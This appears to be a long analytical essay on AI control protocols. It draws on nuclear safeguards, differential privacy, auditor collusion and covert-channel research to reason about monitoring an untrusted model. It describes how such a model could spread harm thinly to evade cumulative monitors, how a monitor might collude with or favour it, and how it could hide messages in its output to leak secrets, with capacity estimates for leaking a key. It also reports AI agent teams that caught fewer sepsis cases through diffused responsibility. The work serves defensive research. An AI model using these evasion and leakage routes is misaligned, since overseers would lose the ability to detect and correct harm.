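| Best possible if the pattern were known | 82% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The cumulative test in this comparison checks the running total after every period, unlike the single end-of-year test in the 16-period example, and the two figures of 26% match only by coincidence. It performs badly against a late loss because the loss has to stand out against the errors of the whole year. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) gives a similar result for a model reprocessing plant, where a cumulative test had about an 11% chance of detecting a 30 kg loss in the last of 23 periods.

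Page's test did much worse in a plant with a smaller inventory, where most pairs of balances had a correlation of 0.33. It caught the steady loss 9% of the time, and even an inspector who knew the pattern would have caught it only 15% of the time. Inspectors also have to estimate the correlations. Burr and Hamada (2014) found in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* that modest mistakes in these estimates did little harm on average over many simulated plants, but could still matter at a particular plant.

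The most useful warning for AI monitoring comes from the 60-period plant that Avenhaus and colleagues studied. When a thief took 50 kg over 40 of the 60 periods, Page's test on the transformed balances detected the theft between 96% and more than 99% of the time, depending on when it began. When the thief spread the same 50 kg evenly over all 60 periods, the test detected it 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. This is probably because the predictions are based on earlier balances, so a loss that has always been there looks normal. When the theft ran from the first period to the 40th, the test detected it only after it had stopped.

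The cumulative test was better at detecting a constant loss, although the loss had to be very large. When 500 kg was taken evenly over all 60 periods, it detected the loss 90% of the time, compared with 22% for separate tests of the transformed balances. Avenhaus and colleagues recommended combining a cumulative test with one based on transformed balances.

Most of these tools were invented for purposes other than detecting theft. Page's test came from industrial quality control, where a machine can drift out of adjustment by accident. Avenhaus and colleagues trace the transformation to K. B. Stewart, who in 1958 wanted a more accurate opening inventory. Safeguards experts adopted both methods and adjusted *k* and *h* for the thefts they feared.

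### When harmless questions add up

A cap limits the total damage without anyone having to recognise an attack. The best-developed example began with Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), which considers a database containing one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of *n* people. Anyone may choose a group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and the database's answer is wrong by at most *E*. The answer to a question about 5,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

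Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker who asks for the total of every possible group can recover nearly the whole database. If each answer is within *E* of the true total, the attacker looks for any list of *n* bits whose totals are also within *E* of the answers. For the group of people whose bit is 1 in this list but actually 0, the list's total is the size of the group and the true total is 0. The published answer is within *E* of both, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to the opposite mistake, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the bits right.

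Asking about every group would take 2^10,000 questions, which is impossible. But Dinur and Nissim found a practical attack in which the number of questions grows only slightly faster than *n*. It works if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 100 in this example. A database that answers this many questions must therefore either add substantial noise or reveal most of its secrets. They also showed that less noise is enough if the database limits the number of questions.

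This result led to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It requires the published results to be almost equally likely whether or not any particular person's data is included. If *D* and *D′* are databases that differ in one person's record, a randomised method *M* must satisfy

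Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible results *S*. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

The definition lets the database's owner set a budget because privacy losses add up. If one answer can change the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and another by e^ε₂, together they can change them by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The owner fixes a total ε, subtracts each answer's ε from it and stops answering when nothing is left. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count, where ε is that count's share of the budget. With a total budget of 1, the owner can publish one count with a typical error of 1.4, or 100 counts with typical errors of 141 each.

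Such a budget raises no false alarms because it doesn't distinguish attackers from honest researchers. But honest researchers get less accurate answers, even if nobody ever attacks.

### The census that the Census Bureau attacked

The US Census Bureau published about 7.7 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308.7 million people, or roughly 25 per person. It had swapped some households' records between neighbourhoods to protect confidentiality. The Bureau later tested this protection by treating the published tables as a set of simultaneous equations and solving for the individual records behind them.

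The reconstructed records matched the confidential ones exactly on census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population. If ages could differ by a year, the figure was 71%. The Bureau then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data containing names and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population. It estimated that an attacker with better outside data could identify as many as 179 million.

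In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guesswork. In their simulation, chance could account for most of the matches. This is a serious criticism of the 46%, since many blocks contain people with similar characteristics. John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau addressed it in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023) by looking at people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most people on their block, because guessing the majority's characteristics would give the wrong answer for them. An attacker could infer both race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million such people.

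The Census Bureau announced in 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. The Bureau was adopting a method that had existed for 12 years, but the creation of differential privacy is much closer to an invention prompted by an attack described in writing.

Users can push a cap upwards, as they did with the Census Bureau's privacy budget, ε. In April 2021 the Bureau released trial data with a total ε of 12.2. After users asked for more accuracy, it raised the total to 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing) for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. At ε = 17.14, the definition allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million. This formal guarantee is weak, although the noise may protect people much better than the worst case suggests.

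### Adding up suspicion about an AI model

To catch distributed attacks, an operator has to add up suspicion across steps, tasks and copies of a model. Copies matter because operators often run many at once. If 16 copies each contribute one-sixteenth of the harm and the operator keeps a separate score for each, the calculation is the same as for 16 separate accounting periods. Under the assumptions of that example, the chance of detection is 10%, compared with 26% if the operator combines the scores.

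Page's test stores only one number for each series it follows. Storing the work itself takes more space, but engineers need it because a cumulative alarm doesn't identify which tasks were harmful. If the alarm comes from the combined scores of 200 tasks, engineers who can audit 20 a day would need ten days to read them all, and could audit nothing else in that time.

Cumulative scores can also turn a small bias into a reliable false alarm. Suppose a team writes security tools, and its harmless work scores a tenth of a standard deviation above the company average. After 1,000 tasks, the team's total will be 3.2 standard deviations too high, and a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm about 94% of the time. Comparing the team with its own past would correct for this, unless an untrusted model did the past work and was already causing harm. That harm would then be part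 of the baseline and go undetected, just as Page's test missed the theft that lasted for all 60 periods. A baseline from people or a trusted model would avoid this problem, as long as the tasks were similar.

The nuclear analogy fails in one important respect, because stolen material simply adds up, whereas two software changes may be dangerous only in combination. If neither change looks at all suspicious, adding up their scores won't help. The monitor has to examine the combined result, for example by comparing the current program with the last fully reviewed version. This resembles the overall balance, which compares the first inventory with the last and ignores those in between.

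A cap on total activity doesn't depend on suspicion scores. An operator could require a full human review after a fixed number of changes to sensitive code, or limit how much data all copies of a model combined can export in a month. A separate limit for each copy would let the total grow with the number of copies. Exported data and money are easy to count, but the harm in a software change isn't. Limiting the number of changes is a crude substitute, because one change may do more damage than 1,000 others.

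## What must change when the monitor may side with the model it watches?

Adding up suspicion scores helps only if the monitor scores changes honestly and competently. In the company with 20 audits a day, if the monitor gives harmful changes low scores, they stay out of the engineers' queue and the running total stays low. A monitor may fail to report harm for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

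| Reason for silence | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The monitor sees the harm and hides it because it is cooperating with the model | Break the tie between the two and re-check the monitor's verdicts |
| Shared blind spot | The monitor misses the harm because it has the same weakness as the model or another monitor | Use a monitor that makes different mistakes |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The monitor leaves the problem for someone else to find or fix | Make one reviewer answerable for the finished result |

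A remedy may achieve nothing if it targets the wrong problem. Rewarding a monitor for reporting doesn't help if it can't detect the harm, and adding a second monitor doesn't help if each relies on the other to check.

### When a side deal pays

Economists have studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a three-level organisation with a principal who owns the business, a supervisor, and an agent who does the work. In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only how many pieces arrive, so a supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults.

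If the supervisor and the worker can't secretly exchange money or favours, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. But a supervisor on a fixed wage also has no reason to refuse a bribe. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, the worker will pay up to $100 to avoid it, and the supervisor loses nothing by accepting.

A reward for reporting faults changes this. In a simplified version of the argument, a side deal pays when

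*k* × *G* > *R*,

where *G* is the worker's gain from the supervisor's silence, *k* is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor, and *R* is the reward the supervisor gives up. The share is usually below 1, because secret payments are risky and often take the form of favours, which are worth less than cash. If *G* is $100 and *k* is 0.6, a reward of $60 removes the reason for the deal. The owner pays it only when the supervisor reports a fault, so if one batch in 20 is faulty, the average cost is $3 a batch.

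The owner can also reduce *G* by penalising the worker less, although the worker then has less reason to be careful. Tirole argues that the threat of collusion limits the incentives an organisation can use and pushes it towards impersonal rules. Third, the owner can reduce *k* by making favours harder to return. In Tirole's account, long relationships help people keep such deals, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

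Whether rewards for reporting work depends on the type of evidence. They work in Tirole's 1986 version of the model, where the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. A supervisor who could invent faults might collect the $60 by accusing an innocent worker. In the 1985 example, the supervisor can falsify the report and the owner has no other information about quality. The supervisor and the worker then choose whichever report earns them the most money together, and the owner gains nothing by hiring a supervisor. To avoid this, the owner needs information that the pair can't control, such as customers' complaints or an independent re-check.

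A supervisor can also take a bribe to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport. A supervisor who never looked has no evidence to hide, so a re-check has to establish whether the supervisor should have found something.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such remedies work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution. The rules already barred an auditing firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant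 would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which a random 233 came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

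- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

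The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the repeat readings found 59% over it. 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

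The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop. Some misreporting continued, and particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely polluting plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

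The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks leaves room for side payments, and re-checks without random assignment leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the results might weaken after two years if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

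### Why rewards may not work on an AI monitor

Tirole's owner can outbid the worker because the owner knows that supervisors want money. Operators don't know what an AI monitor wants, or whether it wants anything, so they can't calculate *R*. A monitor with the same aims as the untrusted model also wouldn't need a bribe. If both are copies of one model, the monitor might stay silent because it would have done the same thing, so operators would have no bribe to block. Tirole cites the closest human parallel, the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French state enterprises, where foremen usually sided with their workers.

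Training, like pay, can make a monitor report more often. But operators can reward only the reports they can verify, so the monitor might learn to make only those.

Other parts of the Gujarat reform carry over better, because an operator can use them without knowing the monitor's motives. The operator can choose a monitor at random from several and give each review to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier reviews. The operator can also block communication between the model and its monitor except through the work itself, although the work could still contain hidden signals. A monitor without memory can't add up suspicion over many steps, so an ordinary program should keep the running totals.

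Re-checks of an AI monitor's work would mainly show the operators when to replace it, whereas in Gujarat they put the auditors' income at risk.

A monitor can also be too lenient without cooperating with the model it watches. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge an action more favourably when they recognise it as their own. Leniency towards related models appears to be weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for language models, found that AI judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) considers the wider evidence that judges favour their own output, describes the effect as "real but small", and attributes most of it to writing style.

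In *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, no judge scores a model from its own developer. That simple rule can remove this kind of favouritism, but models from different developers can still miss the same things.

### How much a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors each miss a harmful change with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both monitors always miss the same changes. Then

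P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that two independent monitors both miss a harmful change, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful changes and *r* is 0, both miss 1%. If *r* is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. Adding the second monitor cuts misses by nine-tenths when *r* is 0, but by only about a third when *r* is 0.6.

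Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

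The programs were very good individually. Of the 27, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 130 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Perhaps some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

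The published counts also show that a second program was still worth having. A typical version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a typical pair failed together on about 13, compared with only 0.4 if failures had been independent. The second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, rather than the nearly 2,000 expected under independence. For programs this reliable, the probability that two independent versions both fail, *p*², is so small that even a correlation of about 0.02 accounts for most of the joint failures.

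Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one problem, with short programs written mostly by people with little professional experience. In the original paper they concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they didn't reject it.

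### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Correlations between language models are often much higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

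*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent.

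Using models from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest figure, 0.60, was for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges with publicly available weights were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between the more accurate models. A monitor from a different developer is therefore a reasonable first choice, but operators need to measure the correlation.

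These figures come mainly from labelling and comparison tasks, and correlations may differ for code review. Some items were also ambiguous, although Kohli found heavily correlated errors even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. All these errors were accidental. A model working against its operators would have reason to prefer harm that its monitor overlooks, so the correlation in an attack could be higher.

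### When everyone leaves it to someone else

People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same tendency in AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Twenty-eight patients had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. With treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

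In some runs, one agent built the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't message each other. Every agent in a team used the same model, and none had instructions to cause harm. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to trade off misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or a team on one task, may therefore be a poor guide to how a team will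 behave on another task.

The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The table shows how much several changes helped across the five models, and how much of each improvement those three behaviours explain.

| Change from the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
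|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 | 6% |
| A safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| A safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any file. The written requirements hardly affected testing or noticing, and probably worked by making every agent more cautious. Code review did not reliably help, whether by dedicated agents, the other coders or the manager, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

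For the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the team's chain of command raised the ethics scores of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. The study covers only Anthropic's models and did not test agents monitoring a hostile model. The sepsis transcripts were judged by another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already knew how each run had ended.

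The same failure could easily occur in a control protocol. A monitor might pass a doubtful change because engineers audit the work, while the engineers skip that change because the monitor gave it a low score. Assigning one reviewer to the finished program would help, and that reviewer could also look for changes that are dangerous only in combination.

But concentrating responsibility makes collusion more damaging. If the safety lead is a copy of the untrusted model, it has the authority to change anything. Operators can reduce this danger by giving the role to a trusted model or a person. The Gujarat reform balanced the two risks by making one auditor responsible for each plant, choosing that auditor at random, and having someone else repeat some of the measurements.

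### Choosing and testing a monitor

A weaker monitor can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an operator has one monitor that misses 10% of harmful changes and wants to add another. When the miss rates *p* and *q* differ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

If a candidate for second monitor misses only 5% of harmful changes, but its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first monitor's, the two together miss 4.4%. With an independent candidate that misses 30%, they miss 3%. The independent candidate would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached 44%.

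If the operator can run only one monitor, the choice depends on how likely the strong monitor is to collude. Suppose it colludes with probability *c* and then reports nothing. Its overall miss rate is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 5%, which exceeds the weaker monitor's 30% when *c* is above about 26%. Below that, the strong monitor catches more on average, but with probability *c* it catches nothing.

Operators can measure *p*, *q* and *r* only with test cases whose answers they already know. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) created such cases by planting errors in real scientific papers to see whether AI reviewers would find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea in economics, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the supervisor reports it.

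Planted cases also save human time. Repeating 20% of a monitor's verdicts, as in Gujarat, would mean reading 200 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks, but the engineers can audit only 20. Someone has to write the planted cases, but a simple program can check whether the monitor ranked them among the most suspicious and remove them before the engineers start reading. If a monitor catches all of 59 planted cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. Measuring the correlation between two monitors' misses takes more cases. With 300 planted cases and monitors that each miss 10%, the operator should expect about three joint misses if the monitors are independent and 19 if the correlation is 0.6.

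The pattern of a monitor's misses can help identify their cause. If the monitor misses a planted flaw no matter who appears to have written the work, it probably has a blind spot. If it reports the flaw in a person's work but passes the same flaw in the model's, favouritism or collusion is more likely. If it mentions the flaw in its written reasoning but leaves it for a later reviewer, the likely problem is diffusion of responsibility.

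Operators would want independent monitors and planted cases even without the threat of collusion, because honest monitors also make mistakes. Collusion is a stronger reason for assigning monitors at random and using a fresh copy for each review. Planted cases are least effective against collusion, because a monitor that recognises a test can report the planted flaw and still stay silent about real harm.

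## What must change when messages can be hidden in ordinary text?

Operators can block every direct channel between an untrusted model and its monitor, but the monitor still has to read the model's work. The model could hide messages in that work to collude with the monitor, instruct another copy of itself, or leak company secrets to someone outside.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer at least has evidence of a fault, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

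In one of Lampson's examples, a program could encode data in the customer's bill, which the program's owner has to receive. The customer can restrict the form that bills take, which cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information. A covert channel is one that isn't meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the speed of the computer, which can reveal something to another program running at the same time.

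A model's reports and code are legitimate channels in this sense, so operators can't simply close them. Lampson considered several rules for confining a program:

- It must have no memory from one use to the next, or it could collect data now and hand it over later.
- If it calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program needs confinement too.
- The customer must determine everything that goes into its legitimate and covert channels, which Lampson called masking. A customer could work out the bill from published prices, for instance.

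The first two rules carry over to AI fairly directly. Notes that an untrusted model leaves for its next session are a form of memory, and a second untrusted model that receives its work needs the same restrictions as the first. Masking is harder to apply, because an operator who determined every word of a report would not need the model. For covert channels, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative, to accept some leakage and limit how much information the channels can carry.

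### From missile silos to the prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, came to the problem of hidden messages through arms control. By his later account, the US government was considering a scheme in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed to know that the Americans had not forged the reports, so each report would carry an authenticator, a string of extra digits that a forger couldn't produce. The Americans needed to read the reports to make sure they contained nothing else.

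Simmons realised that the authenticator could itself hold a message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that if the sender and receiver use *l* of an authenticator's *r* bits for a hidden message, only *r* − *l* bits remain to protect against forgery. With 20 bits protecting against forgery, a forger who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. If ten of those bits carry a hidden message, the chance rises to one in 1,024. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. Simmons also showed that detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

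The missile story rests on the memory of one person, Simmons, who wrote it down about 20 years later, partly from old notes he no longer understood. A reader familiar with Cold War missiles doubted the background (ScienceBlogs, 2018). According to the same article, the NSA accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. In an informal remark quoted by Leichter (2014) in *nuclear arming codes*, a mailing-list message, John Gilmore credits Simmons with providing cryptographic protocols for test-ban treaties. These let countries place sensors on each other's territory that would report only what the treaty allowed. The link to treaty verification therefore seems sound, even if some details of the missile story are wrong.

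In 1983 Simmons described the problem with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden agrees to pass letters between them if the warden can read everything, and hopes to trick one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners know this, but they have no other way to communicate. They therefore need to authenticate their letters, and they hide the escape plan in the authenticators.

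Simmons's result prompted at least one new defence. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposes an authentication system that provably has no room for a hidden message, with treaty verification and international banking as possible uses. This defence is difficult to extend to language because it requires defining exactly what a valid message looks like, which a designer can do for an authenticator but nobody can do for a paragraph.

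### A warden who reads and a warden who rewrites

Later work on steganography distinguishes a passive warden, who only reads the letters, from an active warden, who also changes them. In a control protocol, a monitor that scores a text is a passive warden, and a trusted model that paraphrases the text before anyone else sees it is an active one.

Reading alone may not detect hidden messages, because cryptographers have proved that they can be practically indistinguishable from ordinary ones if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The proof also assumes that the sender has a good supply of ordinary messages to imitate, which a language model can produce itself. An active warden avoids the problem by changing every message, whether or not it looks suspicious.

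Postal censors in the Second World War altered mail to disrupt messages that might be hidden in it. They deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. They also reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The recipient was evidently expecting a particular word.

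Operators who paraphrase a model's output are using the censors' method. Surveys of steganography were retelling this story by the late 1990s, so the defence was in the research literature long before anyone needed it for language models.

### How much gets through after rewriting

Suppose a text has room for some number of hidden bits, and rewriting flips each one independently with probability *p*. Information theory gives the most that a recipient can reliably recover per hidden bit:

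*C* = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) measures how uncertain the recipient is about whether a bit has flipped. At *p* = 0 there is no uncertainty, and the whole message gets through. At *p* = 0.5 each bit is as likely to arrive wrong as right, so the recipient learns nothing about the message.

The table applies this to the company whose untrusted model completes 1,000 tasks a day. It assumes that the output of each task can hide 50 bits, for a total of 50,000 bits a day. The last column shows how many tasks the model would need to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

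| Chance that rewriting flips a bit | Capacity left per hidden bit | Capacity left per day | Tasks needed to leak the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rewriting) | 1 | 50,000 bits | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 26,600 bits | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 5,900 bits | 22 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 1,450 bits | 89 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 360 bits | 355 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

At *p* = 0.4, rewriting removes 97% of the capacity, but a model that runs continuously could still leak the key in a little over two hours. These figures are best cases for the attacker, since short messages need more repetition than the formula implies. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a suitable code can get information through a noisy channel however small the sender's effect on it, as long as the effect isn't zero.

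Near *p* = 0.5, the capacity is approximately 2.9 × (0.5 − *p*)², so halving the gap between *p* and 0.5 cuts the capacity to about a quarter, as the rows for 0.4 and 0.45 show.

Flipping more bits doesn't always destroy more information. If rewriting flips 60% of the bits, the recipient can reverse them all and reduce the error rate to 40%. A paraphraser therefore needs to be unpredictable as well as thorough. If it always swapped "dead" and "deceased", a recipient who knew this would lose no information.

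The formula also assumes that paraphrasing is equally likely to flip every hidden bit, which isn't true in practice. Suppose it completely scrambles half of the bits and leaves the other half alone. The average flip rate is then 25%, and the formula gives a capacity of 0.19. But a recipient who knows which half survives can read it perfectly, so the true capacity is 0.5. The surviving bits might be encoded in a report's facts, which a good paraphrase has to preserve. If two people agreed in advance that a father's death means "go ahead", the recipient could still read the signal after the censor reworded the message.

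Rewriting alone therefore won't stop a patient sender, and operators also need to limit volume. The total leak is at most

*N* × *b* × (1 − *H*(*p*)),

where *N* is the number of texts that reach the recipient and *b* is the number of hidden bits that each could carry. If only 20 pieces of work a day leave the company, with *b* = 50 and *p* = 0.4, the limit is about 29 bits a day. Leaking the key would then take more than four days, and a company that replaced its keys every day would make the leak useless. Like the privacy budget in a database, this limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

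The weak point is *b*, because nobody knows how many equally acceptable versions of a report a model could have written. If there are 2^50 versions, the choice among them can carry 50 bits. Operators can lower *b* without measuring it by asking for less free text. For example, a form that accepts one of eight answers can carry at most three bits.

### How the Pentagon chose a tolerable leak

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), often called the Orange Book, put numbers on this kind of limit. To reach the higher security ratings, developers had to search their systems for covert channels and measure or estimate the fastest rate at which each could leak information.

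The criteria described a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many older computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as an ordinary device could print them. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because removing them could be very expensive. The department also wanted systems to be able to record use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could spot a serious leak.

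The figure of one bit per second was an adjustment to a threat that security engineers had known about since at least 1973. The department chose it by weighing the harm of a leak against the cost of fixing the channel, since nothing in the attack itself points to that number.

A tolerable rate also depends on how large the secrets are. At one bit per second, a program could leak about 10,800 characters of text in a day, which is a small part of a large archive, but it could leak a 128-bit key in just over two minutes. The company's model, with no rewriting, could send 50,000 hidden bits a day, or about 0.6 bits per second. By the 1985 standard, that would be slow enough to tolerate in most settings but fast enough to warrant recording. Rewriting at *p* = 0.4 would cut the rate to about 0.02 bits per second, too slow to warrant recording, but the key could still leak in about two hours. An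 operator protecting a few short secrets should therefore limit the total number of bits that could escape before the secrets change.

### What paraphrasing costs

The most obvious drawback of rewriting is lost precision. "Dead" and "deceased" are interchangeable in a telegram, but a contract or a medical note may depend on the exact term. Freer rewriting by the trusted model destroys more hidden bits but also puts more of the real content at risk.

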